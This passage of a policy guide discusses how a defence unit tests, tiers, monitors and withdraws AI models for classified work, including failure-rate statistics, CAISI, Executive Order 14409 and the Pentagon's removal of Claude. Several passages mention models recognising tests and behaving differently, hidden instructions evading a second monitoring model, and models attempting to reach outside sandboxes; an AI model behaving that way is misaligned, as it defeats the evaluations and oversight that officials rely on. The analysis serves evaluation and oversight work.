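Real tests usually violate the assumption of independence. The unit has perhaps 60 good past mornings, so it gets 300 summaries by running version 3 on each morning five times. If version 3 handles a morning well on the first run, it will probably do so on the others, so the repeats add less evidence than new mornings would.

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. If each morning gets *m* runs and the results for one morning have a correlation of *r*, then *n* trials are worth roughly

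*n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

independent ones. With five runs and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 summaries are worth about 100, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 3%. If all five runs always agree, they are worth 60, and the bound is 5%. A clean test can't reveal the correlation, because every result is the same. The unit has to borrow a figure from tests in which the model did fail, or assume the worst. More past mornings help much more than more runs.

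Correlation can also make failures happen together. Twenty failures a day on a large platform sounds tolerable if they are scattered among 2 million prompts, but they could equally come in one burst, when every office receives the same oddly formatted report and every copy of the model misreads it.

The bound also assumes that the model behaves the same way in the test as at work, and evaluation awareness can break that assumption too. If Model A recognised 96% of its misuse trials as tests and always behaved well in those, the unit would need 7,500 clean trials to learn as much as it would from 300 unrecognised ones, and 7.5 million to reach a bound of 1 in 100,000. If the model recognised every trial, no number would be enough. This problem applies mainly to conduct, because a model that drops a caveat by mistake probably does so whether or not it suspects a test.

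Counting trials can support claims of failure rates of about 1 in 100, or 1 in 1,000 with a lot of money. Claims of rarer failures have to rely on controls around the model. Suppose 300 clean trials show that Model A addresses at most 1% of emails wrongly, and another 300 show that a software check lets through at most 1% of wrongly addressed emails. Together they suggest that at most about 1 in 10,000 emails would go to a wrong address, using 600 trials instead of the 30,000 needed by counting alone. This works only if the check doesn't fail on the same emails as the model. A fixed list of addresses meets that condition fairly well, but a second language model doesn't, because a hidden instruction that gets past one may get past both.

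### Evidence from the developer and the defence department

A model's developer has more evidence about it than anyone else, because it holds the training records and sees millions of real sessions. But it also wants the sale and chooses what to disclose. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) says that AI safety claims still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies or by vendors they select. This is slightly overstated, since the government runs its own tests, but it is true of most of the evidence a supplier will give the unit. The official should use the developer's evidence to find problems, since a developer has little reason to invent a failure, but should be slower to accept it as proof that there are none.

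The department and the NSA can test on secret networks with real data, which almost no outsider can do. They have nothing to sell, but they are under orders to bring in new models quickly. The NSA's attempts to find ways out of a network provide the best available evidence on confinement. The unit still has only its own test to show whether the morning summary is any good.

### CAISI since June 2026

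CAISI, NIST's testing centre, neither sells models nor is waiting to use one in its own work. Tom's Hardware reported that by May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models. According to NIST (2026), developers often give it models with reduced or removed safeguards, and its agreements with them support testing in classified environments. Tests of a model without safeguards show what the weights can do if every filter fails, which matters for Tier 4. They don't show how Model A will behave with its filters on, or how often those filters will block a legitimate report.

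The public can no longer see most of this work. After reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models, Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let it publish where possible and work alongside the NSA (*CAISI Letter*, Senator Budd's office, 26 June 2026). CAISI did release its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in July, so any order either did not cover Chinese models or had not yet taken effect. By November CAISI had stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press report, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

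According to the same report, CAISI has no permanent leader, and two former officials said anonymously that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that findings could be softened to please the industry, while others think closer ties could bring the centre more money. The Associated Press puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, gives $15 million and calls that too little to assess models systematically. CAISI has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

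It still publishes methods. On 24 November it asked for comments on a draft about measuring uplift, the extra ability that a model gives its user (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). Kelley reports that NIST's new platform for grading models covers only selected areas. An outsider can therefore learn how the government tests models but rarely what it found. An authorising official is better placed, because evaluators from several agencies take part in CAISI's work through its TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts. The unit should ask its agency's taskforce member for anything on version 3.

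### The voluntary tests under Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The NSA's director decides which models are strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The president expressly ruled out using this part of the order to create mandatory licensing or preclearance.

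The White House finished the framework by its August deadline. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, describes the tests as measuring how well a model can attack computers. They don't produce the kind of pass or fail result that the unit needs. If the NSA designates Model A as covered, the unit learns that the model is good at hacking. That hardly matters if the model only writes summaries without tools, but if it runs as an agent on a Secret network, a high score should make the official more cautious and is a reason to grant it fewer permissions.

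A missing designation shows even less, since Model A could be weak at hacking or just untested. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. Semafor relays a Politico report that the vetting would cover only top American products and exempt cheaper ones.

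Outsiders can't check any of this. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration declined to hand over key documents after a freedom-of-information lawsuit. The government needs to protect its test questions, but that doesn't justify keeping cleared officials in other agencies from knowing which models it has tested.

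The NSA's director also helps set the threshold and then decides which models cross it. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists proposes adding federally funded research centres, such as MITRE's national security centre and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres have secure facilities and suitable staff and don't depend on developers for money, a rare combination that would suit Tier 4 requests well. They aren't wholly independent, though, because they work under contract to the defence department, which wants the models.

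The government has also restricted models without any systematic test. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Brennan Center notes that the department had only a consultative role in designing the classified tests. According to Sexton, the order followed another company's discovery of a jailbreak, and the government later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had changed. A restriction like this is a good reason to ask the supplier about the flaw, and lifting the restriction doesn't show that the flaw has been fixed.

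### The auditors promised under the September accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now includes xAI's models, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the four layers each company should have: internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent board members that oversees the other three. The accord creates no legal requirement, though Trump called it morally binding.

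The companies have since promised to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. But there is no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Because the hiring deadline comes first, an auditor could start work before the company has settled the standards to audit against. The auditor's job is also unclear. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls work, but in the White House's December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the job is "to monitor model safety", a much larger task.

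The obvious weakness is that each company picks and pays its own auditor. Sexton sees the same danger in proposals for licensed private verifiers, which could become rubber stamps, and adds that private firms will have more trouble getting classified information than a government agency would. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece in *Fortune*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited audits of this kind, so she has an interest in the answer, but the question is fair. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, also questions whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluations will produce meaningful oversight.

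Four of the eight companies with agreements for the department's classified networks did not sign: Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Reflection. If Model A's maker did sign, the unit should make the contract conditional on seeing the auditor's full report and being told the auditor's fee, which tests the auditor chose for itself and what the company refused to show it. Even a thorough audit would cover only the company's controls, and the auditor won't have read the unit's Secret reports.

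### Independence, access and secrecy

| Evidence from | What the testers can see | Main reason for doubt | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Weights, training records and real sessions | It wants the sale | Finding known failures |
| The department and the NSA | Secret networks and real data | They have orders to adopt quickly | Judging confinement |
| CAISI | Unreleased models and models without safeguards | Few staff, and closer ties to the White House | Comparing models |
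| An outside auditor | Whatever the company opens to it | The company pays | Checking the supplier's own controls |
| The unit | Its own reports, instructions and tools | It asked for the model | Judging the summaries |

No row has both full access and full independence. Access should count for more when assessing reliability. Even an honest auditor who has never seen an intelligence report can't tell whether a summary lost an important caveat. The unit can also correct for its own bias by letting another cleared office regrade a sample. Independence matters more when assessing conduct, because the results are easier to explain away and both the developer and the unit would like to do so.

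Secrecy reduces the value of any of these tests. The official should give no weight to a test unless someone on the staff has read the result, the version number and the test conditions. "The NSA has looked at it" may be true and reassuring, but it could mean a week of attacks on a different version of the model.

### Drafting on CUI: approve

Suppose the unit's personnel section asks to use version 3 for letters about leave, pay and postings. The letters contain staff members' personal data, which is CUI. The model has no tools and works only from what the clerk pastes in, and a mistake could waste some of the office's time or money. The request scores 1, 0 and 1, which puts it in Tier 1.

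The Level 5 host has an ATO that covers the data, and the supplier's terms bar it from training on what staff enter. The clerks check 50 sample letters and find no errors. With a sample that small, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 6%. That would be poor for an agent, but here the clerk knows the case, reads every line and can correct the letter before it goes out.

The official approves the request for drafting. Deciding who gets leave would need a new score because it is a different task and a wrong answer would do more harm.

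### Searching Secret reports: restrict

The analysts want version 3 to search the unit's Secret reports, including those in the RIVER and HARBOUR compartments, and to draft the morning summary from what it finds. The request scores 3 for the compartments, 1 for searching, and 2 because the summary could mislead a commander. The total of 6 puts the request in Tier 3.

Suppose the host and supplier checks are complete, and the misuse tests were clean but the model often mentioned being tested. That is tolerable for a model that can only read and draft, and whose access is already limited by software. The leak test is the first difficulty. None of the 100 planted RIVER records reached a HARBOUR session, but that result is consistent with a leak rate of up to 3%, and Tier 3 requires 300 records. The testers made four attempts on each record, but these don't count as 400 separate records because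 all four attempts on a record meet the same label and the same filter.

Another problem is that the test of the summaries is too small to show that version 3 is better than the analysts it would help, though it may well be as good. In 300 runs on 60 past mornings, it twice left out an important report, both times on the same morning. If the 300 runs count as independent trials, the failure rate could be as high as 2.1%, or about five mornings a year. The rate could be nearly 8%, or about twenty mornings a year, if the result is counted as one bad morning in 60. Analysts who summarised the same 60 mornings by hand missed an important report on three of them.

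The official restricts the request. Until the unit has planted another 200 records and found no leaks, Version 3 may search only RIVER reports, and only for the eight analysts with access to them. Ordinary software must list every report that the summary doesn't cite, and an analyst must look through that list before the summary goes out. Nobody may treat the summary as the only warning of an attack. These conditions target the failures that the tests found or couldn't rule out, while giving the analysts most of what they asked for.

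### Acting on a Secret network: refuse

An operations officer then asks for a Version 3 that would fetch reports from other offices, change the shared schedule of what collectors should watch, and email the results to forty people, all without approval. The data still scores 3, acting unsupervised scores 4, and a wrong schedule could leave a border unwatched, which scores 2. The total is 9, which is Tier 4.

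At 200 actions a day, the model would take about 50,000 actions in a working year. To show that it would make no more than one serious error a year on average, the unit would need about 150,000 independent trials without one. It has 300, which is consistent with as many as 500 serious errors a year. A longer test would help only a little, because version 3's output mentions tests so often that clean results in misuse scenarios show little about how it would behave in real work. Nobody outside the unit and the supplier has tested these tools, and changes to the schedule can't be undone quickly.

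The official refuses, and should explain what kind of request would have a better chance, since the officer will otherwise resubmit the same one with more test results. If version 3 only proposed changes, and a person approved each one before software sent it to a fixed list, the power score would fall to 2 and the total to 7, which is Tier 3. The officer would have to accept a slower service. At 200 approvals a day, people would soon approve without reading, so the unit would need to limit proposals to perhaps ten a day.

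### Objections to the tiers

The people who want the model soonest will object that tiers slow adoption. The defence secretary wants new models in use within 30 days of release, and analysts who read forty reports by hand miss things too. The objection is weak for low tiers, since a Tier 1 file takes a few days once the host has its ATO. It is stronger for Tier 3, where a unit that has never collected past mornings' reports or written grading rules could spend months on its first request. Comparing the model with people doing the same work helps here, because the file then shows what is lost by waiting. If analysts miss as many reports as the model does, an official who delays for six months should have to explain what the delay will achieve.

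Teams will also be tempted to game a points scheme. A team that wants Tier 2 will tend to rate its worst plausible error as only a nuisance, and one that needs 300 clean trials will tend to choose easy ones. Someone outside the team should therefore score the harm and choose the test cases, and the official should describe the worst error in a sentence before seeing the total. These steps don't eliminate the problem, but they leave a record, so after an accident an investigator can see who scored a fuel shortage as a nuisance. Without tiers, teams would be just as optimistic, but their reasoning would be in a paragraph about "acceptable risk" that is much harder to check.

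An ATO that rests only on the published host rules would have had no place for the two missing reports, and no reason to treat a search assistant differently from an agent that can rewrite the collection schedule. Some will still call the model review a duplicate of the ATO, and they are right that the unit shouldn't run two approval processes with two signatures. The authorising official can demand evidence about the model before signing the ATO. The tier, test results and limits on use can go into the same package as a few extra pages, without repeating the host evidence.

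## Keeping a clearance current and withdrawing it

The official has approved version 3 of Model A to search RIVER reports and draft the morning summary. That clearance covers only version 3, and AI developers now replace their leading models every few months. Version 4 may arrive before the analysts have learned what version 3 tends to get wrong, and the unit will have to decide whether to keep version 3 or switch to a newer model it hasn't tested. The unit also needs a way to stop using a model altogether, as the Department of Defense had to do with Claude in 2026.

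### The 30-day target

In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, which Courtney quotes, defence secretary Pete Hegseth told the department's chief AI officer to arrange deliveries so that staff get the latest models "within 30 days of public release". He made this a "primary procurement criterion", so a supplier that can't deliver that fast could lose the contract. Hegseth also ordered a Barrier Removal Board to meet monthly, with the power to waive any requirement that isn't in statute. He reasoned that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

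The 30 days start at the model's public release, so a slow transfer to the Secret network leaves less time for testing. Courtney objects that the board deals with obstacles one at a time, after they have caused a delay, and doesn't create a standing process for one service to accept another's approval.

No statute requires the unit's tests of its morning summary, so the board could presumably waive them. The official should list each test with the harm it is meant to catch, so that anyone who waives the leak test knows they are accepting a risk to RIVER's sources.

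The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 defence bill would put the 30-day objective into law for AI platforms that serve many parts of the department. It would also create a registry of each system's version history, performance and security status, which would help officials check whether anyone has already tested a particular version. But the draft's only measures of success are how long the department takes to evaluate, authorise, deploy and update a system. An office judged only on speed has a reason to shorten its tests. Also counting the versions it later had to withdraw would give it a reason to keep the useful tests.

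### How FedRAMP treats a new model

Under FedRAMP's current approach to significant changes, introduced in 2025, a cloud provider sorts each change by type. Routine maintenance needs no notice. The provider tells agencies about an "adaptive" change after making it, but must warn them before a "transformative" one, such as moving the service to a different underlying cloud. A change that raises the service's security level needs a new assessment.

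FedRAMP lists adding a model to an already approved AI service as an example of an adaptive change, as long as no new service receives federal customers' data. An agency could therefore learn about the new model after its staff have started using it. FedRAMP rewrote its rulebook in July 2026, so an official should confirm the current categories and notice periods with the provider.

This approach makes sense for protecting data, since a new model in the same data centre doesn't send information anywhere new. But it doesn't help an office if the new model starts making mistakes in the office's letters. The office can address this in its contract by requiring advance notice of every new version and the right to keep using the old one for a set period, such as six months.

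### Freeze, retest everything, or retest what changed

The unit has three basic policies to choose from. It can freeze version 3 for a year, repeat every test for each new version, or repeat only the tests that a change could affect. The costs are easier to compare with numbers, so suppose that a full set of Tier 3 checks takes 300 staff hours:

| Check | Hours |
|---|---|
| Host and supplier papers | 30 |
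| Access filter and 300 planted records | 45 |
| 300 summaries, at half an hour each | 150 |
| 300 misuse scenarios, at a quarter of an hour each | 75 |

The unit can spare 50 hours a week. It needs a week to carry the new file to the Secret network and check its fingerprint, and the official needs a week to decide. Model A's maker releases version 4 on 1 March 2027, version 5 on 31 May, and a new version every 13 weeks after that.

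| Policy | Hours a year | Version 4 enters use | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze for a year | 300 | Never | Known flaws stay, and the supplier may end support |
| Retest everything | 1,200 | 26 April | Testing takes up nearly half the year, and tired graders miss errors |
| Retest what changed | 900 | 15 April | Somebody misjudges what the change affects |

The third policy saves less time than its name suggests when a model gets new weights. The access filter runs before the model reads anything, so new weights don't affect it, and the host and supplier papers may need only a quick look. But new weights could change any summary or the outcome of any misuse scenario, so both of those checks have to be repeated, and they make up 225 of the 300 hours. The policy saves much more time when the change is smaller, such as a new batch of reports in the library.

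None of these dates meets the 30-day target. If the unit had 100 hours a week instead of 50, it could finish the 225 hours of tests and approve version 4 by 31 March. A commander who insists on the target can meet it by lending the unit more graders, without cutting the tests.

For the morning summary, it makes most sense to freeze version 3 and test every second release, with the full set of checks once a year. This takes about 525 hours a year. The unit should still read the supplier's notes on each release and bring forward any release that fixes a security flaw. The personnel section needn't wait, because checking 50 letters about leave takes only a day or two.

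A unit can freeze a model at its approved version only if it controls the model file. If the model runs on the supplier's cloud, the unit will lose that version when the supplier retires it, regardless of what the approval letter specifies.

When the unit tests version 4, it should run both versions on reports from the same past mornings and have analysts look most closely at the summaries that differ. A new version can do better on average and still have a new fault. Version 4 might omit fewer reports but drop more caveats, and analysts wouldn't be watching for this because they have learned to look for missing reports.

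### Events that reopen a clearance

Scheduled renewals catch slow changes, but some events should prompt a review sooner. The approval should list these events, the checks to repeat after each one, and what happens to the model until those checks are finished.

| Event | What to check again | Until then |
|---|---|---|
| New weights, including a fine-tuned or compressed copy | Summaries and misuse | Keep using the old version |
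| A changed system prompt (the standing instructions) or filter | A sample of summaries, refusals and misuse | Keep the old instructions |
| A new tool | The tier, then hidden-instruction tests | Leave the tool off |
| New data | Labels and planted records; a new decision if the data is more sensitive | Keep the data out of the library |
| A new owner of the supplier | Ownership, access to the model and contract terms | Continue, unless the law forbids it, but accept no updates |
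| An incident | Whatever failed, and anything that relies on it | Suspend the affected use |

Administrators are most likely to overlook changes to the system prompt, because they can make them in a minute without moving a file between networks. But in Anthropic's weakened sandboxes, clear written limits cut a model's attempts to reach outside by at least two thirds. Deleting those limits to shorten the prompt removes a safeguard that the misuse test results depended on.

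A change of owner, by contrast, does not alter the copy of version 3 already on the network, so stopping the summary that day would achieve little. Stopping it may be worthwhile when the new owner issues its first update, because that could change the model.

A change in where a system is used, or for what purpose, should also reopen its clearance. Courtney notes that the Army assesses a system separately for its office network and for devices in the field. The House draft would have the department set rules for fielding systems quickly after material changes to software, models, data or "operational context", and set timelines for reviewing approved uses. If a crisis raises the unit's workload from 40 reports a day to 200, version 3 is working outside the conditions of its test even though nobody has changed it.

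### What to log and what to watch

For each summary, the system should record the fingerprint of the weights, the instructions, the reports the model opened, its output, the analyst's corrections and every action the software blocked. One blocked attempt to open a HARBOUR file does no harm, but ten in a week would suggest that the instructions are unclear or that the model is trying to get around them.

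Counting failures in daily use reveals problems slowly. Suppose version 3's rate of summaries that omit an important report rises from 1% to 5%. In a month of 21 working days, the unit would have about one chance in three of getting no bad summary. Analysts also can't count omissions they never notice. One analyst should therefore read all the reports on one randomly chosen morning each week and compare them with the summary. That gives the unit about 50 checks a year.

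Each week, software can rerun the model on work from a few past mornings. If the weights, instructions and settings haven't changed, the results should differ only by the usual random variation. A sudden shift would suggest that somebody has changed a setting without recording it.

The logs are as sensitive as the reports they quote. A log of RIVER sessions belongs in the RIVER compartment, and a combined log of every session would be more valuable to a spy than most of the reports. The unit can divide the review between a security officer, who sees the times, file labels and blocked actions without the text, and an analyst with RIVER access, who reads a sample of the content. Neither should report to the person who asked for the model. A second model could read everything first and flag anything unusual, but it would need its own clearance, and the UK AI Security Institute has found that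 agents are getting harder to monitor.

The developer normally watches for misuse in its own cloud but can't do that on an isolated Secret network. If a model starts to misbehave there, the unit using it may be the only one that knows. The unit should agree in advance on what it may tell the developer. The version number, the settings and the kind of error will often be harmless, though an official with the right authority has to confirm this each time. The text of a report can go only to the developer's cleared staff who need it, on an approved system. Counts can also be sensitive, because "40 refusals in reports about one port" reveals an interest in the port.

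The developer also has to warn the unit about problems found elsewhere. If another customer finds that version 3 obeys instructions hidden in a certain file format, the unit needs to know that day. The contract should set a deadline for these warnings and name a contact, since the developer has no other way to learn which offices run copies of its model on closed networks.

### Incident reporting in the 2027 defence bill

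Section 1501 of the House Armed Services Committee's draft would set up one programme for reporting AI incidents across the defence department. An incident would include any event in which an AI system:

- causes unintended operational, safety or security harm;
- operates outside its approved safety, legal or mission limits;
- materially worsens performance in real or realistic conditions; or
- behaves in a way that could foreseeably have caused significant harm.

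Reports of near misses are often the most useful, because nobody has been hurt and people are more willing to talk. People can report that a model has exceeded its limits only if the approval states them. An official who cleared Model A "for intelligence support" would have trouble showing that the model had gone beyond its approval.

Staff would also have to report exploitable weaknesses. A designated official would decide whether each report needs a response from the whole department, one programme or a local office. For department-wide problems, the department would have to write a corrective plan and confirm that any fixes were in place before operational use continued. This would help with the main danger of running many copies of one model, which is that they share the same faults. If one office found a fault, the department could stop using that version elsewhere.

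The draft protects service members, civilian staff and contractors from retaliation for reporting in good faith. It requires "prompt" reports but sets no deadline in hours, and it lets the department decide whether to share lessons. A small unit could therefore report a problem with version 3 and never learn that three other units had reported the same one.

The programme is not yet in force. The draft dates from May 2026, and Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) reports that the full committee approved its bill on 4 June. The House passed the bill in July. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the Senate's version had passed only in committee. Both chambers still had to agree on a single text, and section 1501 could be changed or dropped.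 A unit can adopt the four definitions now, since it doesn't need a statute to keep its own list of incidents.

### Removing Claude from classified systems

The best public evidence on withdrawing a model comes from Claude, which the Pentagon began removing after the dispute over contract terms. In late February 2026, President Trump told most agencies to stop using Anthropic's products immediately but gave the Pentagon six months, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech over AI safety dispute*. The order did not result from a failed test, so the episode shows how hard it is to remove a model, but not whether the Pentagon would notice a dangerous one.

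The Pentagon had few alternatives ready. Elon Musk's xAI had become the second company approved for classified work only that week (Michigan Public, *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic*, 2026). In mid-March the department's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products that forces were using in operations in Iran (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). In June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026).

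Replacing Claude with another model was much easier than moving the work people had built around it. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American, "It's simple to swap out the models and to install new ones" (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*). But Reuters reported on 19 March that Palantir's Maven Smart Systems, a platform for intelligence analysis and targeting, used many prompts and workflows that engineers had written with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software. Developers elsewhere stood to lose agents they had made for sifting large amounts of data.

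A workflow is a chain of automated steps, and each step depends on how the model before it usually formats its output. If Claude always put a date first and its replacement puts a place name there, the next program may fail or, worse, file the report under the wrong day. Nobody can find all such assumptions by reading the prompts, so staff must run each workflow with the new model and check the output. The altered system then needs approval again.

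Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies how people rely on machines, told Scientific American that she worried about the early weeks with a new model. Staff have learned where Claude tends to go wrong and check those places, but its replacement makes different mistakes.

Some staff resisted the move away from Claude. Reuters found that some were "slow-rolling" it because they were still building workflows with Claude, and that a chief information officer at a federal agency planned to delay in the hope of a settlement. Others went back to searching data by hand in Excel. Military forces were reportedly still using Claude in the conflict with Iran after the designation.

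Emil Michael, the department's research chief, said on 10 September that "about 90%" had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. According to Vincent, he also said that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". The move was much faster than one contractor's estimate in March that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Either the estimate was too high or the department shortened the process. In support of the replacements, Michael said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok faster, but this doesn't show whether either is as accurate as what it replaced. He also didn't specify whether the 90% referred to users, systems or tasks, and the remaining 10% could include the hardest cases.

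The department appears to have stopped using Claude and Anthropic's other products about a month late. The Korean news site iNews24 gives the end of August as the original target and cites a BBC report of 5 October that the department had stopped. It is less clear whether every contractor had also stopped by then.

### Fallbacks, drills and waivers

Six months was tolerable because the dispute was about terms. If testers had found Claude passing secrets between compartments, another week would have been too long. The unit needs an emergency stop as well as a plan for orderly replacement. The duty officer should be able to switch Model A off at any hour, on suspicion alone, and the analysts should be able to produce that morning's summary without it. They should write the summary by hand once a month to keep up the skill and give the unit a fresh human baseline.

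A fallback needs a contract with a second supplier, and that supplier's model must already be on the Secret network, with its own clearance for the summary and working prompts. If the unit chooses Model B, testing it takes about another 300 hours in the first year. Running it beside Model A one morning a week keeps its prompts working and shows the analysts where it tends to fail. Small offices may not have the resources for this, but they probably don't need a fallback model if they can do the work by hand for a month.

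Running two models on one host protects the unit if it loses a supplier, but not if it loses the host. Claude's removal left the cloud and much of the surrounding software in place, which made the change easier. The unit should also keep its prompts, past mornings, answer lists and grading rules in ordinary files that it owns, so that it can start testing a replacement the next day. If they exist only inside a supplier's product, the unit may have to recreate them.

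For the first few mornings with a new model, analysts should check its whole summary against the reports, regardless of its average test score. They can return to lighter checks once they have a record of its mistakes.

Some offices will ask to keep using a withdrawn model a little longer, or to start using a new one before testing is finished. Both requests can be reasonable. Suddenly changing tools may endanger an ongoing operation more than using the old model for another two weeks. But the people asking are often those with the most work invested in the model, and, as the delays over Claude showed, some will be hoping that the order is dropped. A waiver should name the task, the person who accepts the risk, the extra checks that apply and the date it ends. It should never override a legal requirement, and a second extension should need a more senior signature than the first. The software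 should cut off access automatically on the end date, so that continued use requires a new decision.
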